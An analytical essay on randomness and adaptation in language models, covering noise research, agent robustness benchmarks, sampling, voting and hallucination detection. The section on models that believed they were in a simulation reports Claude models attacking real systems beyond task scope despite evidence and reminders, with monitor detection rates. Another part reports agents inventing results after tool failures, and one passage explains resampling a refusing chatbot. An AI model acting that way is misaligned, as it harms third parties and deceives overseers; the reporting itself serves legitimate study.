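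The two claims are compatible if the variability that models depend on is noise. However, Hochstein's evidence that models depend on variability concerns the quality of text. Prose may read better when a model does not always choose the most likely next word, but this does not make it useful for two runs to reach different decisions about the same patient. Choosing words at random also does not require outputs to differ between runs, since Qin and colleagues built a server that repeats them. Hochstein's prediction that models will never be deterministic is therefore too strong as a claim about what engineers can build, though it may hold for the services companies choose to sell. He presents the lack of adaptive capacity as his own judgement and reports no test of it.

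A model computes its output probabilities from the context, so a sampled answer, unlike a coin toss, carries information about the situation. A single output is therefore rarely just adjustment or just noise. For example, the 90/10 version of the clinic's model escalates an urgent message with probability 0.9. That probability reflects the urgency, but a random draw determines whether the model escalates a particular message. The labels "adjustment" and "noise" can still describe shares of the variation across many outputs.

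The objection also explains why removing randomness can make a system worse. If a model gives "escalate" a probability of 40 percent for urgent messages and 10 percent for routine ones, sampling catches 40 percent of the urgent messages. Greedy selection always takes the likelier option, which is never "escalate", so it removes the adjustment along with the noise and catches none. This doesn't contradict Conant and Ashby, because a better fixed rule is available. Escalating every message with a probability above 25 percent would catch all the urgent messages and none of the routine ones. Sampling uses the information in the probabilities less efficiently than this rule does.

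A system can also adjust to its situation by changing how random its outputs are. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its rate of random movement. The bacterium adjusts the rate to its surroundings, while the direction of each movement remains noise. A language model might similarly spread its probability over many continuations when asked for a story and concentrate it on one when asked for a sum. A tester using the law of total variance would miss this adjustment if the average output stayed the same, so they would also have to compare the spread of outputs in each situation.

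Another objection is that human judgement is noisy too. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) collected evidence that professionals disagree about identical cases far more than their managers suppose. Their best-known example is an audit of an insurance company. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*, the audit gave 48 underwriters, the staff who set premiums, a series of cases. Kahneman said the cases were realistic and routine for these specialists, such as insuring financial firms against fraud (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise*, 2019). To measure disagreement, the audit took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two.

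*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book, reports that the median difference was 55 percent. For a policy with an average price of $10,000, that would mean one underwriter asking $7,250 and another $12,750. The median difference was 43 percent among the claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. When Kahneman and colleagues asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they would expect, the median answer was 10 percent. One executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, through business lost to high quotes and losses on low ones.

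These figures seem to conflict with Hollnagel's remark that performance variability is "not random but systematic", recorded in FRAM workshop's *FRAM 2009 Impressions* (2009), the informal notes of a meeting. Both may be right, because the audit compared different people. Kahneman and colleagues divide noise into level noise (some judges are harsher than others overall), pattern noise (judges differ in how they respond to particular cases) and occasion noise (the same judge varies from one time to another). An underwriter who always charges more than her colleagues is systematic, but the price a customer gets still depends on chance, because whether the file goes to her or to a colleague has nothing to do with the risk.

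Only occasion noise resembles running one model twice, and even that term covers more than noise as defined here. An interview with Kahneman and Sibony in McKinsey Quarterly gives the example of judges whose sentences vary with the outside temperature, but those judges are responding to the wrong feature. Level and pattern noise correspond more closely to the choice between different models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model judging other models' answers agreed with itself 86 percent of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, while different models agreed with each other 76 percent of the time. It cites two earlier studies in which agreement among people was 81 percent and 66 percent. If those figures describe different people judging the same answers, they should be compared with the 76 percent for different models, which falls between them.

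*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also found that the choice of judge mattered a great deal. Three models rated whether 141 responses were safe. Differences between the models' overall rating levels accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Noise between repeated runs contributed less than 0.5 percent, largely because it averages out over many responses, but it was a large component of the variance for any single response.

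Human noise does not make noise in a model more valuable. Kahneman and colleagues regard human noise as a defect and recommend reducing it, for instance by averaging independent judgements. Their evidence undermines the assumption that human variability is mostly adjustment, but it cannot show how much of that variability is adjustment, because an audit holds the file constant and so removes the differences between cases that an underwriter might usefully respond to. Variability is easier to study in models. Wang notes that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and answer a question afresh, whereas a tester can run a model on the same input as often as necessary.

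### Purpose, feedback and accountability

Even a response that follows the right feature may fall short of what a good nurse does. Part of the difference might be that she has a purpose, sees the results of her actions and has to answer for them. Each of these could be necessary for a response to count as an adjustment, or could just be something people happen to have.

Judging the response requires a purpose, but the system need not have one of its own. The fourth version of the clinic's model, which escalates only routine messages, has the same variance split as the one that escalates only urgent messages, so neither can be called better until somebody states what the model is for. Ashby allowed for this by separating the regulator from a controller that sets its target, as a householder sets a thermostat. The thermostat adjusts the heating to the cold without having any aims. Setting the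 target from outside works less well when the target is wrong for a particular case. For example, a nurse who gives an urgent drug before the prescription is written has to know why the prescription rule exists as well as what it requires.

Conant and Ashby give a reason to doubt that adjustment requires feedback. A cow keeps its blood at a steady temperature partly through a centre in the brain that increases heat production when the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and it produces more heat before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive" and inferior because something must go wrong before it can act. A model that reads a message correctly and escalates it has also adjusted, even if it never learns what happened to the patient.

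This argument depends on the cause being detectable. Many disturbances in a hospital are unforeseen, and a bad result may be the first sign of one. Sujan and colleagues list four abilities that resilience engineers look for in an organisation: monitoring, responding, anticipating and learning. A model that gives one well-fitted answer and stops has only responded, so it may be able to adjust but still lack adaptive capacity, much as Hochstein maintains. Carlucci and colleagues similarly argue that AI lacks situational awareness. Connecting a model to tools and test results could supply some of the missing feedback, though the model would still have to use it well.

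Accountability is the weakest candidate for a condition. Hochstein's post begins with RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee who unintentionally gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017. The patient died, Vaught lost her job, and a court convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. Hochstein compares the case to a witch-burning. The verdict did not change how her actions related to the situation that day, and a nurse who adapted well would have adapted just as well if nobody could have prosecuted her.

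Accountability matters more when an organisation decides whom to trust with discretion. A nurse who departs from a procedure can explain what she noticed, and her colleagues can check whether it was a good reason. She can also lose her licence. A model can also explain its output, but the explanation may not describe what determined that output, and no court can convict the model. The people who chose to allow its departures from procedure remain responsible for them, though they may have seen neither the patient nor the message.

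## Do AI agents adjust their work to the situation?

The clinic's model makes one decision per message, so a tester can look for adjustment by comparing its decisions across messages. An agent takes many steps towards one goal, and a tester can change its working conditions and see what it does. The agent should change course if the change matters to the task, as when a file has moved, but carry on as before if it doesn't, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". If a tool breaks without warning, the agent should notice and recover.

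The right response to a tool failure depends on the kind of failure. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. In the first, calling the same tool again works. In the second, calling it again wastes time, and the agent has to switch to another tool. In the third, no route to the goal remains, and the agent should stop and report that.

Resilience engineers have a harder test, which is whether a system can adapt to surprises that push it past its usual limits. Every system has limits because its resources are finite. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past them. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch past the usual limits by drawing on new resources, responses and relationships. Woods's example is an emergency department after a mass-casualty disaster,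 when normal routines cannot handle so many patients and the staff have to change how the department works.

### When a working plan stops working

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, started with tasks that an agent could already complete by typing commands into a computer. They then broke one assumption behind the successful method. For example, the folder where the agent used to save its result might no longer accept new files. The instructions and the grading stayed the same, and nobody told the agent about the change. The researchers kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a new one worked. Seven models attempted both versions of each task five times.

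Average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent on the set with the highest original scores, and from 63.6 to 37.6 percent and 56.2 to 39.8 percent on two other sets. A model's score on the original tasks poorly predicted how well it handled the change. GPT-5.4-mini originally scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6, with 94.5 percent to Kimi's 92.7, but after the change it scored 61.9 percent and Kimi scored 74.7.

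Part of the drop could be because the changed tasks were harder. To check, Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, but not how to respond. This recovered 71.7 percent of the lost success on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover the change and replan partway through. Yet weaker models often noticed the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80 percent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its plan in 77.5 percent of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 percent. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed.

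GPT-5.5 probably had an advantage here, because it generated the changed tasks and labelled the stages each run reached, and the researchers kept only tasks it had solved at least once. That advantage would not explain the differences among the other six models.

Training can improve this kind of adjustment, but training only on unchanged tasks helps little. It raised the small model Qwen3-8B's score from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on unchanged tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on changed ones. When half the training tasks contained a change, the model scored 27.6 percent on new changed tasks and still did almost as well on unchanged ones.

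Newer models also miss changes. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) had agents explore an environment and assess how it worked, both before and after a change. The two assessments were identical in 36.3 percent of the eligible episodes, and in 65.6 percent of those with GPT-6 Luna. The agents' accounts of their environment were mostly correct but incomplete, so they could easily miss a change in something they had overlooked.

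### Visible and hidden faults

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. A faulty tool returned either an error message or a result that looked valid but was wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults disappeared after the first call and others were permanent. An agent recovered if it retried after a temporary fault, found another route around a permanent one, or stopped when no other route existed. These were the average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail:

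| What the tool returns | First call only | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81% | 38% |
| A wrong result that looks valid | 28% | 18% |

The 81 percent figure is weak evidence of adjustment, because an agent that simply retried after every error would recover from all such faults without diagnosing any of them. The 38 percent figure is more informative, because a permanent fault requires a different response. To handle a hidden fault, the agent must first question a result that arrived normally.

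The warning made a large difference to some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about 70 percent of tasks when its tools worked correctly. When a tool returned one wrong result, the model completed 7 percent without the warning and 43 percent with it. It could often detect a bad result, but rarely did unless the prompt included an instruction to watch for one.

Larger models recovered better, but the improvement was small. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary success but only 5 points in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits Singh and colleagues' finding that a model's ordinary skill does not always match its ability to adapt.

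An agent that fails to recover from a fault can still report the failure honestly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of cases, and that 6 to 26 percent of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. If the agent reports that the data is unavailable, somebody else can find it, but nobody has a reason to look if the agent invents a figure. Agents invented fewer results when a second model checked their work against the actual tool outputs and told them what to correct.

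### When only the wording changes

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure sensitivity to rewording by dividing an agent's success rate on reworded tasks by its rate on the originals, capping the score at 1. They use similar ratios for tool faults and for harmless changes to the environment. The score is easy to interpret, but it can hide changes in which tasks the agent solves. Suppose an agent solves only tasks A and B with the original wording, and only tasks C and D with the new one. It scores 1, even though the rewording changed all four results.

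A tester might mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt's wording, because an agent that gives different results on identical prompts will also give different results on reworded ones. To isolate the effect of wording, the tester has to run each version of the prompt several times and compare the results task by task.

The position of a message can matter as well as its wording. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites early experiments with coding agents in which error-recovery reminders worked worse as system messages than as user messages.

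### Household robots under stress

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) took its measures from resilience engineering, including Woods's work. It tested ten systems that control a simulated robot on 400 household tasks, such as finding an object and carrying it to another room.

Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning gave an instability score of 0.32. The score measures how much the smoothness of a task changes relative to the size of the disturbance, so zero would mean the rewording had no effect. It has no natural unit and is more useful for ranking systems than for deciding whether one is stable enough.

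The study calculated a recovery cost from the extra planning, movement and risk needed to get back on track, relative to the work that remained. Among successful runs, physical disturbances raised this cost from 11.6 to 36.3. Success rates alone would not have shown how much the systems differed. Reflexion and CoPAL both completed about 56 percent of their tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9.

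For graceful extensibility, the researchers increased the stress on a scale from 0 to 1 and recorded the highest level at which each system still performed acceptably. The results ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. This is a narrower test than Woods's. The researchers chose the disturbances in advance, although it is hard to build unforeseen surprises into a benchmark. The score also measures how much stress a system withstands, whether or not it finds a new way of working.

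No system was best on every measure, and improving a system on one measure could make it worse on another. When the researchers modified a system to cope better with severe stress, it completed more of the work, but its recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6.

### Where a model is uncertain

An agent usually writes a word or phrase such as "wait" or "however" before it changes course. If a model were mainly uncertain at such words, random sampling would mostly vary its line of reasoning and rarely change the routine steps.

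Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They measured the entropy of each token choice across more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. The entropy was below 0.01 for about half the tokens, so those choices were almost certain, and above 0.672 for the most uncertain fifth. With natural logarithms, 0.672 is about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "suppose" and "because", while those with the lowest mostly finished a word or continued a formula or a piece of code. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens.

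They then set one temperature for the forking tokens and another for all other tokens. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens reduced the model's scores more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense.

So in this model and this kind of problem, much of the randomness falls at points where the reasoning can change direction. But entropy can also be high when only the wording is at stake. A model might give "thus" and "so" similar probabilities, though the argument may continue the same way after either. Even when the choice does affect the reasoning, a random draw still determines what happens in a single run, as it did for the clinic's model. An agent that receives an odd result might write "wait" and investigate in one run, but carry on in the next.

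### Models that believed they were in a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first accepted the models' stated belief that everything they encountered was part of the exercise, and called it arguably reasonable. In September, Anthropic's alignment assessment added a fourth incident and revised this view.

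Claude Mythos 5 misread its situation most severely. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from its run, without the preceding context, and asked whether the output came from a real system. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as probably real. In its written reasoning during the run, the model treated the evidence as real for only 1 percent of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated for 72 percent and did not address the question for the rest.

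The comparison is somewhat unfair because the copies were answering a direct question and, unlike the model in the original run, had not been told in a prompt that the internet was out of reach. A person whose employer says that an exercise is sealed off also has some reason to discount odd details. But a mistaken belief does not fully explain what the model did. When the researchers replayed one decision with stronger evidence that the system was real, the model said its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as it had without that evidence. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright in a message that it had reached the public internet.

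The model's recent activity also affected its response. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it was the latest message, but in 40 percent when three turns of the model's work followed it. The reminder was just as relevant after those turns, so they should not have affected the model's response.

Woods describes a similar failure in organisations, which he calls "getting stuck in outdated approaches". People explain away evidence against their current plan, especially under pressure to produce results. His example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after NASA had discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. Both NASA and Mythos 5 were committed to a course of action and interpreted the available evidence in favour of continuing. The causes may have differed, since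 NASA was an organisation under production pressure and Mythos 5 was working alone on a task it had been unable to finish.

An operator can also get a fresh opinion more easily from a model than from an organisation, because a new copy of the model has no stake in the earlier decisions. But the reviewer should see the evidence without the first model's arguments. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not.

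Some of the models' behaviour did change with the features that mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with its website, from 69 to 67 percent of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. In simulated versions of the test, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in 31 and 33 percent of runs respectively, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

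An unreleased research model showed the most encouraging behaviour. When the researchers replayed its run with instructions that let it quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its original target. In the actual incident, it had no such option and attacked outside systems, but it eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped by itself. In July, Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models.

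The September replays suggest that stop was lucky. Starting from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. When the researchers substituted a fictitious company, it never stopped. The evidence therefore influenced the model, but the outcome of any single run depended mostly on chance. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about two times in three. Anthropic warns that the decisions may instead be correlated, in which case a run that had not stopped early might continue indefinitely.

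## When does random variation improve results?

Anthropic's research model stopped its attack because of a lucky random draw, but someone who gets only one run can't rely on such luck. Random variation is more useful to someone who can sample many outputs and recognise a good one. It can also improve a single output, and the early evidence that language models benefit from randomness concerned single outputs.

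### Randomness in a single answer

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that always choosing the most likely token often produced endless repetition. They gave GPT-2, a leading model at the time, the openings of web pages and had it write up to 200 more tokens. With this method, 74 percent of its texts ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28 percent of texts written by people. Each repetition made the phrase more probable, so the model tended to keep repeating it.

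Greedy selection considers only the next token. Beam search looks further ahead by keeping several partial texts and favouring those with the highest overall probability, but its output still looped 29 percent of the time. Part of the problem was the goal of maximising probability, since people rarely write the most predictable text. Holtzman and colleagues suspect this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

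Drawing from the full set of probabilities almost eliminated the loops but made the text incoherent, because the model kept picking from tens of thousands of improbable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which excludes those tokens. With p at 0.95, only 0.36 percent of texts looped, and the text was about as predictable as human writing. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 13.1, compared with 12.4 for human writing, 1.5 for greedy selection and 22.7 for unrestricted sampling. These results support Hochstein's claim in Surfing Complexity that added randomness improved models' output, at least for prose and for a model of that period, but the improvement depended on limiting the randomness.

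Loops are still a concern for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3's reasoning mode and warns that greedy selection can cause worse results and "endless repetitions". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 quickstart* fixes the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95. Google ignores any temperature that customers send to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and says later models will return an error if they send one. For more consistent behaviour, it advises customers to write explicit rules into their instructions. Anthropic's *Migration guide* also recommends prompting.

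In the forum post *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a programmer disputes Google's advice that Gemini 3 works best at its default temperature of 1.0, and says that at this setting the model made unrequested changes to code and introduced bugs. One programmer's experience can't settle whether the advice is right, but results from controlled tests also vary by model.

Some of the clearest gains from randomness come from models that are close to breaking down. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to about two bits per stored number. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.6 improved its accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 percent and reduced the share of answers with loops from 28.8 to 18.0 percent. A smaller model compressed the same way looped almost every time at either setting, and its accuracy stayed near 16 or 17 percent.

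Too much randomness causes a different breakdown. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on a set of multiple-choice questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six scored lower because they more often ran on until they hit the length limit or stopped without stating an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

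Cutting off improbable tokens recovered most of this loss, but it made no clear difference at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 for the models that had kept their accuracy. The test used only 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, so it could have missed small gains. The size of the loss also depended on how a model was trained after its initial learning from text. Two models built on the same base lost 38 and 19 points.

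Between these extremes, temperature often matters little. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of zero and 1 on 1,094 questions testing four models' recall. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found more mixed results. Temperature had almost no effect on two Gemma 4 models. When the other models answered without reasoning, they lost accuracy as temperature rose. One of them, gpt-oss:20b, improved with temperature when allowed to reason at greater length.

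When a model gives a single answer, some randomness can keep it from getting stuck in loops, but there is little evidence that more randomness improves the accuracy of a model that already works properly. Making several attempts improves results more.

### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

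$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one is correct (pass@10) is 0.89. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real gains are smaller because attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together.

More attempts can also change which temperature is best. Suppose a test has two problems. At a low temperature, a model solves the first 95 percent of the time and never solves the second. At a higher temperature, it solves the first 80 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. With one attempt per problem, the low temperature averages 47.5 percent and the higher one 45 percent. With ten attempts, the low temperature still solves only half the test, while the higher one averages 83 percent. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) recommends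 tuning the temperature to the number of attempts. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that extra attempts at one temperature eventually stopped helping, and that different temperatures solved different hard problems.

However, pass@k only measures how often at least one of the k outputs is right. A checker, which can be a test, program, person or model, still has to find a right output by accepting or rejecting each one. With a perfect checker, the success rate equals pass@k. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every right answer and also 10 percent of wrong ones. If p is 0.2, an attempt is right and accepted with probability 0.2, and wrong but accepted with probability 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. So 0.2/0.28, or 71 percent, of the accepted answers are right.

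Further attempts do not raise that figure. They only make it more likely that the checker accepts something:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted | Success with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| 3 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 49% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 4% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 29% | 0% | 100% |

Ten attempts more than triple both the chance of a right answer and the chance that the user receives a wrong answer the checker approved. Harder problems make this worse. If the model is right only once in 100 attempts, only 9 percent of the answers the same checker accepts are right. A checker that wrongly rejects good answers does less damage, because the model can usually produce another good one.

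Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this limit on programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through a much fuller set of tests to find the wrong ones. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the fuller tests more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first try.

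They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and tried different penalties for a faulty one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated computing as free. Easy problems tend to be solved early. A problem still unsolved after many attempts is probably hard, so the next program to pass the tests is more likely to be faulty. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts for some models was zero. In the example above, where 71 percent of accepted answers are right, using the system stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times the value of a right one.

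*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) confirms the basic limit. Weaker models again produced more false successes, on two of the same kinds of programming test and on a third benchmark. The paper also derives when extra judges help a system that accepts an answer only if most of its judges do. They must raise the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Otherwise they lower the share of accepted answers that are right.

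Adding judges could do harm. Suppose each judge has a 90 percent chance of accepting a right answer and a 60 percent chance of accepting a deceptive wrong answer, and always rejects other wrong answers. If 30 percent of wrong answers are deceptive, one judge accepts 18 percent of wrong answers. A majority of a very large panel accepts nearly all the right answers, but also nearly all the deceptive ones, or about 30 percent of wrong answers. If half the candidates are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 83 percent with one judge to 77 percent with the panel. Iyengar found that real language-model judges met the condition for harm on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

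Random variation can produce discoveries in the few fields with checkers that hardly ever accept a wrong answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, asks language models for many changes to a program, runs and automatically scores each new version, and builds further versions on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49. Anyone can confirm a method of this kind by working through the algebra, so such a system can succeed even if most of what it generates is useless.

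### Voting and a million steps

Without a checker, a system can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This can beat greedy selection even if the model has no extra information. Suppose a model could start its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first leads to a wrong answer and the other two to the right one. Greedy selection always takes the first, so it is always wrong, while a random attempt is right 60 percent of the time.

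A majority vote can improve on that 60 percent. With three independent votes, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which totals 0.648. With 101 votes, it is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each vote has only a 0.4 chance of being right, and all the wrong votes agree, three votes lower the chance to 0.352 and 101 votes lower it to about 2 percent. Voting makes the model's most likely answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right. When the wrong votes are spread over many answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it gets more than any other.

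Voting selects the model's most common answer, so it cannot recover a right answer that the model rarely gives. Iyengar reports that on the MATH benchmark, the small model Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 98 percent of problems when given enough attempts, but the majority answer was right for only about 43 percent.

Voting works best on small steps that the model nearly always gets right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

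Their system made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for every move and told it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, it kept collecting answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right one reaches a lead of k first is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

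For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of error is about one in a billion per move, or about one in a thousand over the whole puzzle. The system made every move correctly.

This success depended on very little randomness. The first vote on each move used a temperature of zero and the rest used 0.1. Some variation was necessary because an error that recurred on every call would have won the vote. Variation made the mistakes differ, so correct answers could get more votes. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong and tended to be wrong on the same moves. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

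Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle, and that they supplied the strategy instead of asking the model to find one. The result shows that a system can carry out a known procedure for a very long time if it can divide the procedure into steps that each have one recognisable right answer. Many jobs don't divide this way. Two good replies to an upset customer may share no wording, so counting identical answers would be useless.

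### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement among repeated answers can also show when to distrust a model, even if nobody can tell which answer is right. If a model answers a question about a drug dose ten times and gives six different doses, the user knows to look up the correct one.

Counting different wordings would give too many false alarms, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model, and then calculates the entropy of the groups:

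$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c)$$

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split five, three and two, it is about 1.5 bits. In tests on 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69.

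The measure detects answers that the model makes up differently each time but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it misses a mistake that the model repeats. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) examined such mistakes in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and found that models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty even when they could answer correctly under a different prompt. High semantic entropy is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than low semantic entropy is of a right answer.

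Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer. The classifier flagged likely errors somewhat less accurately than repeated sampling did, but with far less computation. This suggests that much of the model's uncertainty is already present before any random draw, and that sampling is one way of measuring it.

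### Does the randomness itself help?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003) that every random way of doing something has a non-random alternative that works better but takes more thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, developed the idea in his 2008 essay *Worse Than Random*. He argued that if adding noise improves a method, the method must have been doing something worse than chance, and anyone who knows what that is can correct it directly.

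Under greedy selection, GPT-2 got stuck in loops, repeating a phrase because it had just produced it. Random draws broke the cycle. But a developer who knows about the loops can also train a model not to repeat itself, an approach that Holtzman and colleagues mention.

Repeated attempts also benefit from variety, but choosing at random can waste tries on repeats. On a bicycle lock with 1,000 possible codes, someone who tries codes at random, forgetting which ones have failed, needs 1,000 tries on average. Working through the codes in order takes about 500 because it never repeats one.

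The formula for pass@k doesn't require true randomness either. A programmer could run a model with ten fixed seeds, numbered 1 to 10, and get the same ten answers to a problem every time. Those ten could still include a correct answer when a single attempt would fail. A random procedure's average score is an average over all possible lists of seeds, so for any given set of problems, at least one fixed list must do at least as well as that average. This extends the earlier point about the best regulator to systems that make several attempts. But it guarantees only that a fixed list can be as good, while Jaynes claimed that a non-random method would be better. It also provides no way to find the list.

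The argument is weaker when an opponent is trying to exploit the method, as in rock-paper-scissors. Sorting a list is a less clear-cut case. Quicksort picks one item, compares the rest with it to split them into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, an opponent can give it 1,000 items already in order and force it to make 499,500 comparisons. Picking items at random reduces this to about 11,000 on average, whatever order the opponent chooses. But merge sort, which uses no randomness, never needs more than 8,977. A defender of Jaynes could cite it as a better nonrandom method found through extra thinking.

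Random variation can also help attackers, since the pass@k calculation applies to anyone who can recognise a useful answer. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 90 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who asks 50 times has a 99.5 percent chance of getting at least one useful answer.

Another common argument for randomness is that it helps a system explore. A system that always chooses the option that has worked best so far may never learn that another is better. Choosing at random now and then is an easy way to solve this, but a fixed rule also solves it. For example, a system can add a bonus to each option's average result, with a larger bonus for options it has tried less often, and choose the highest total. It will then try neglected options without choosing at random.

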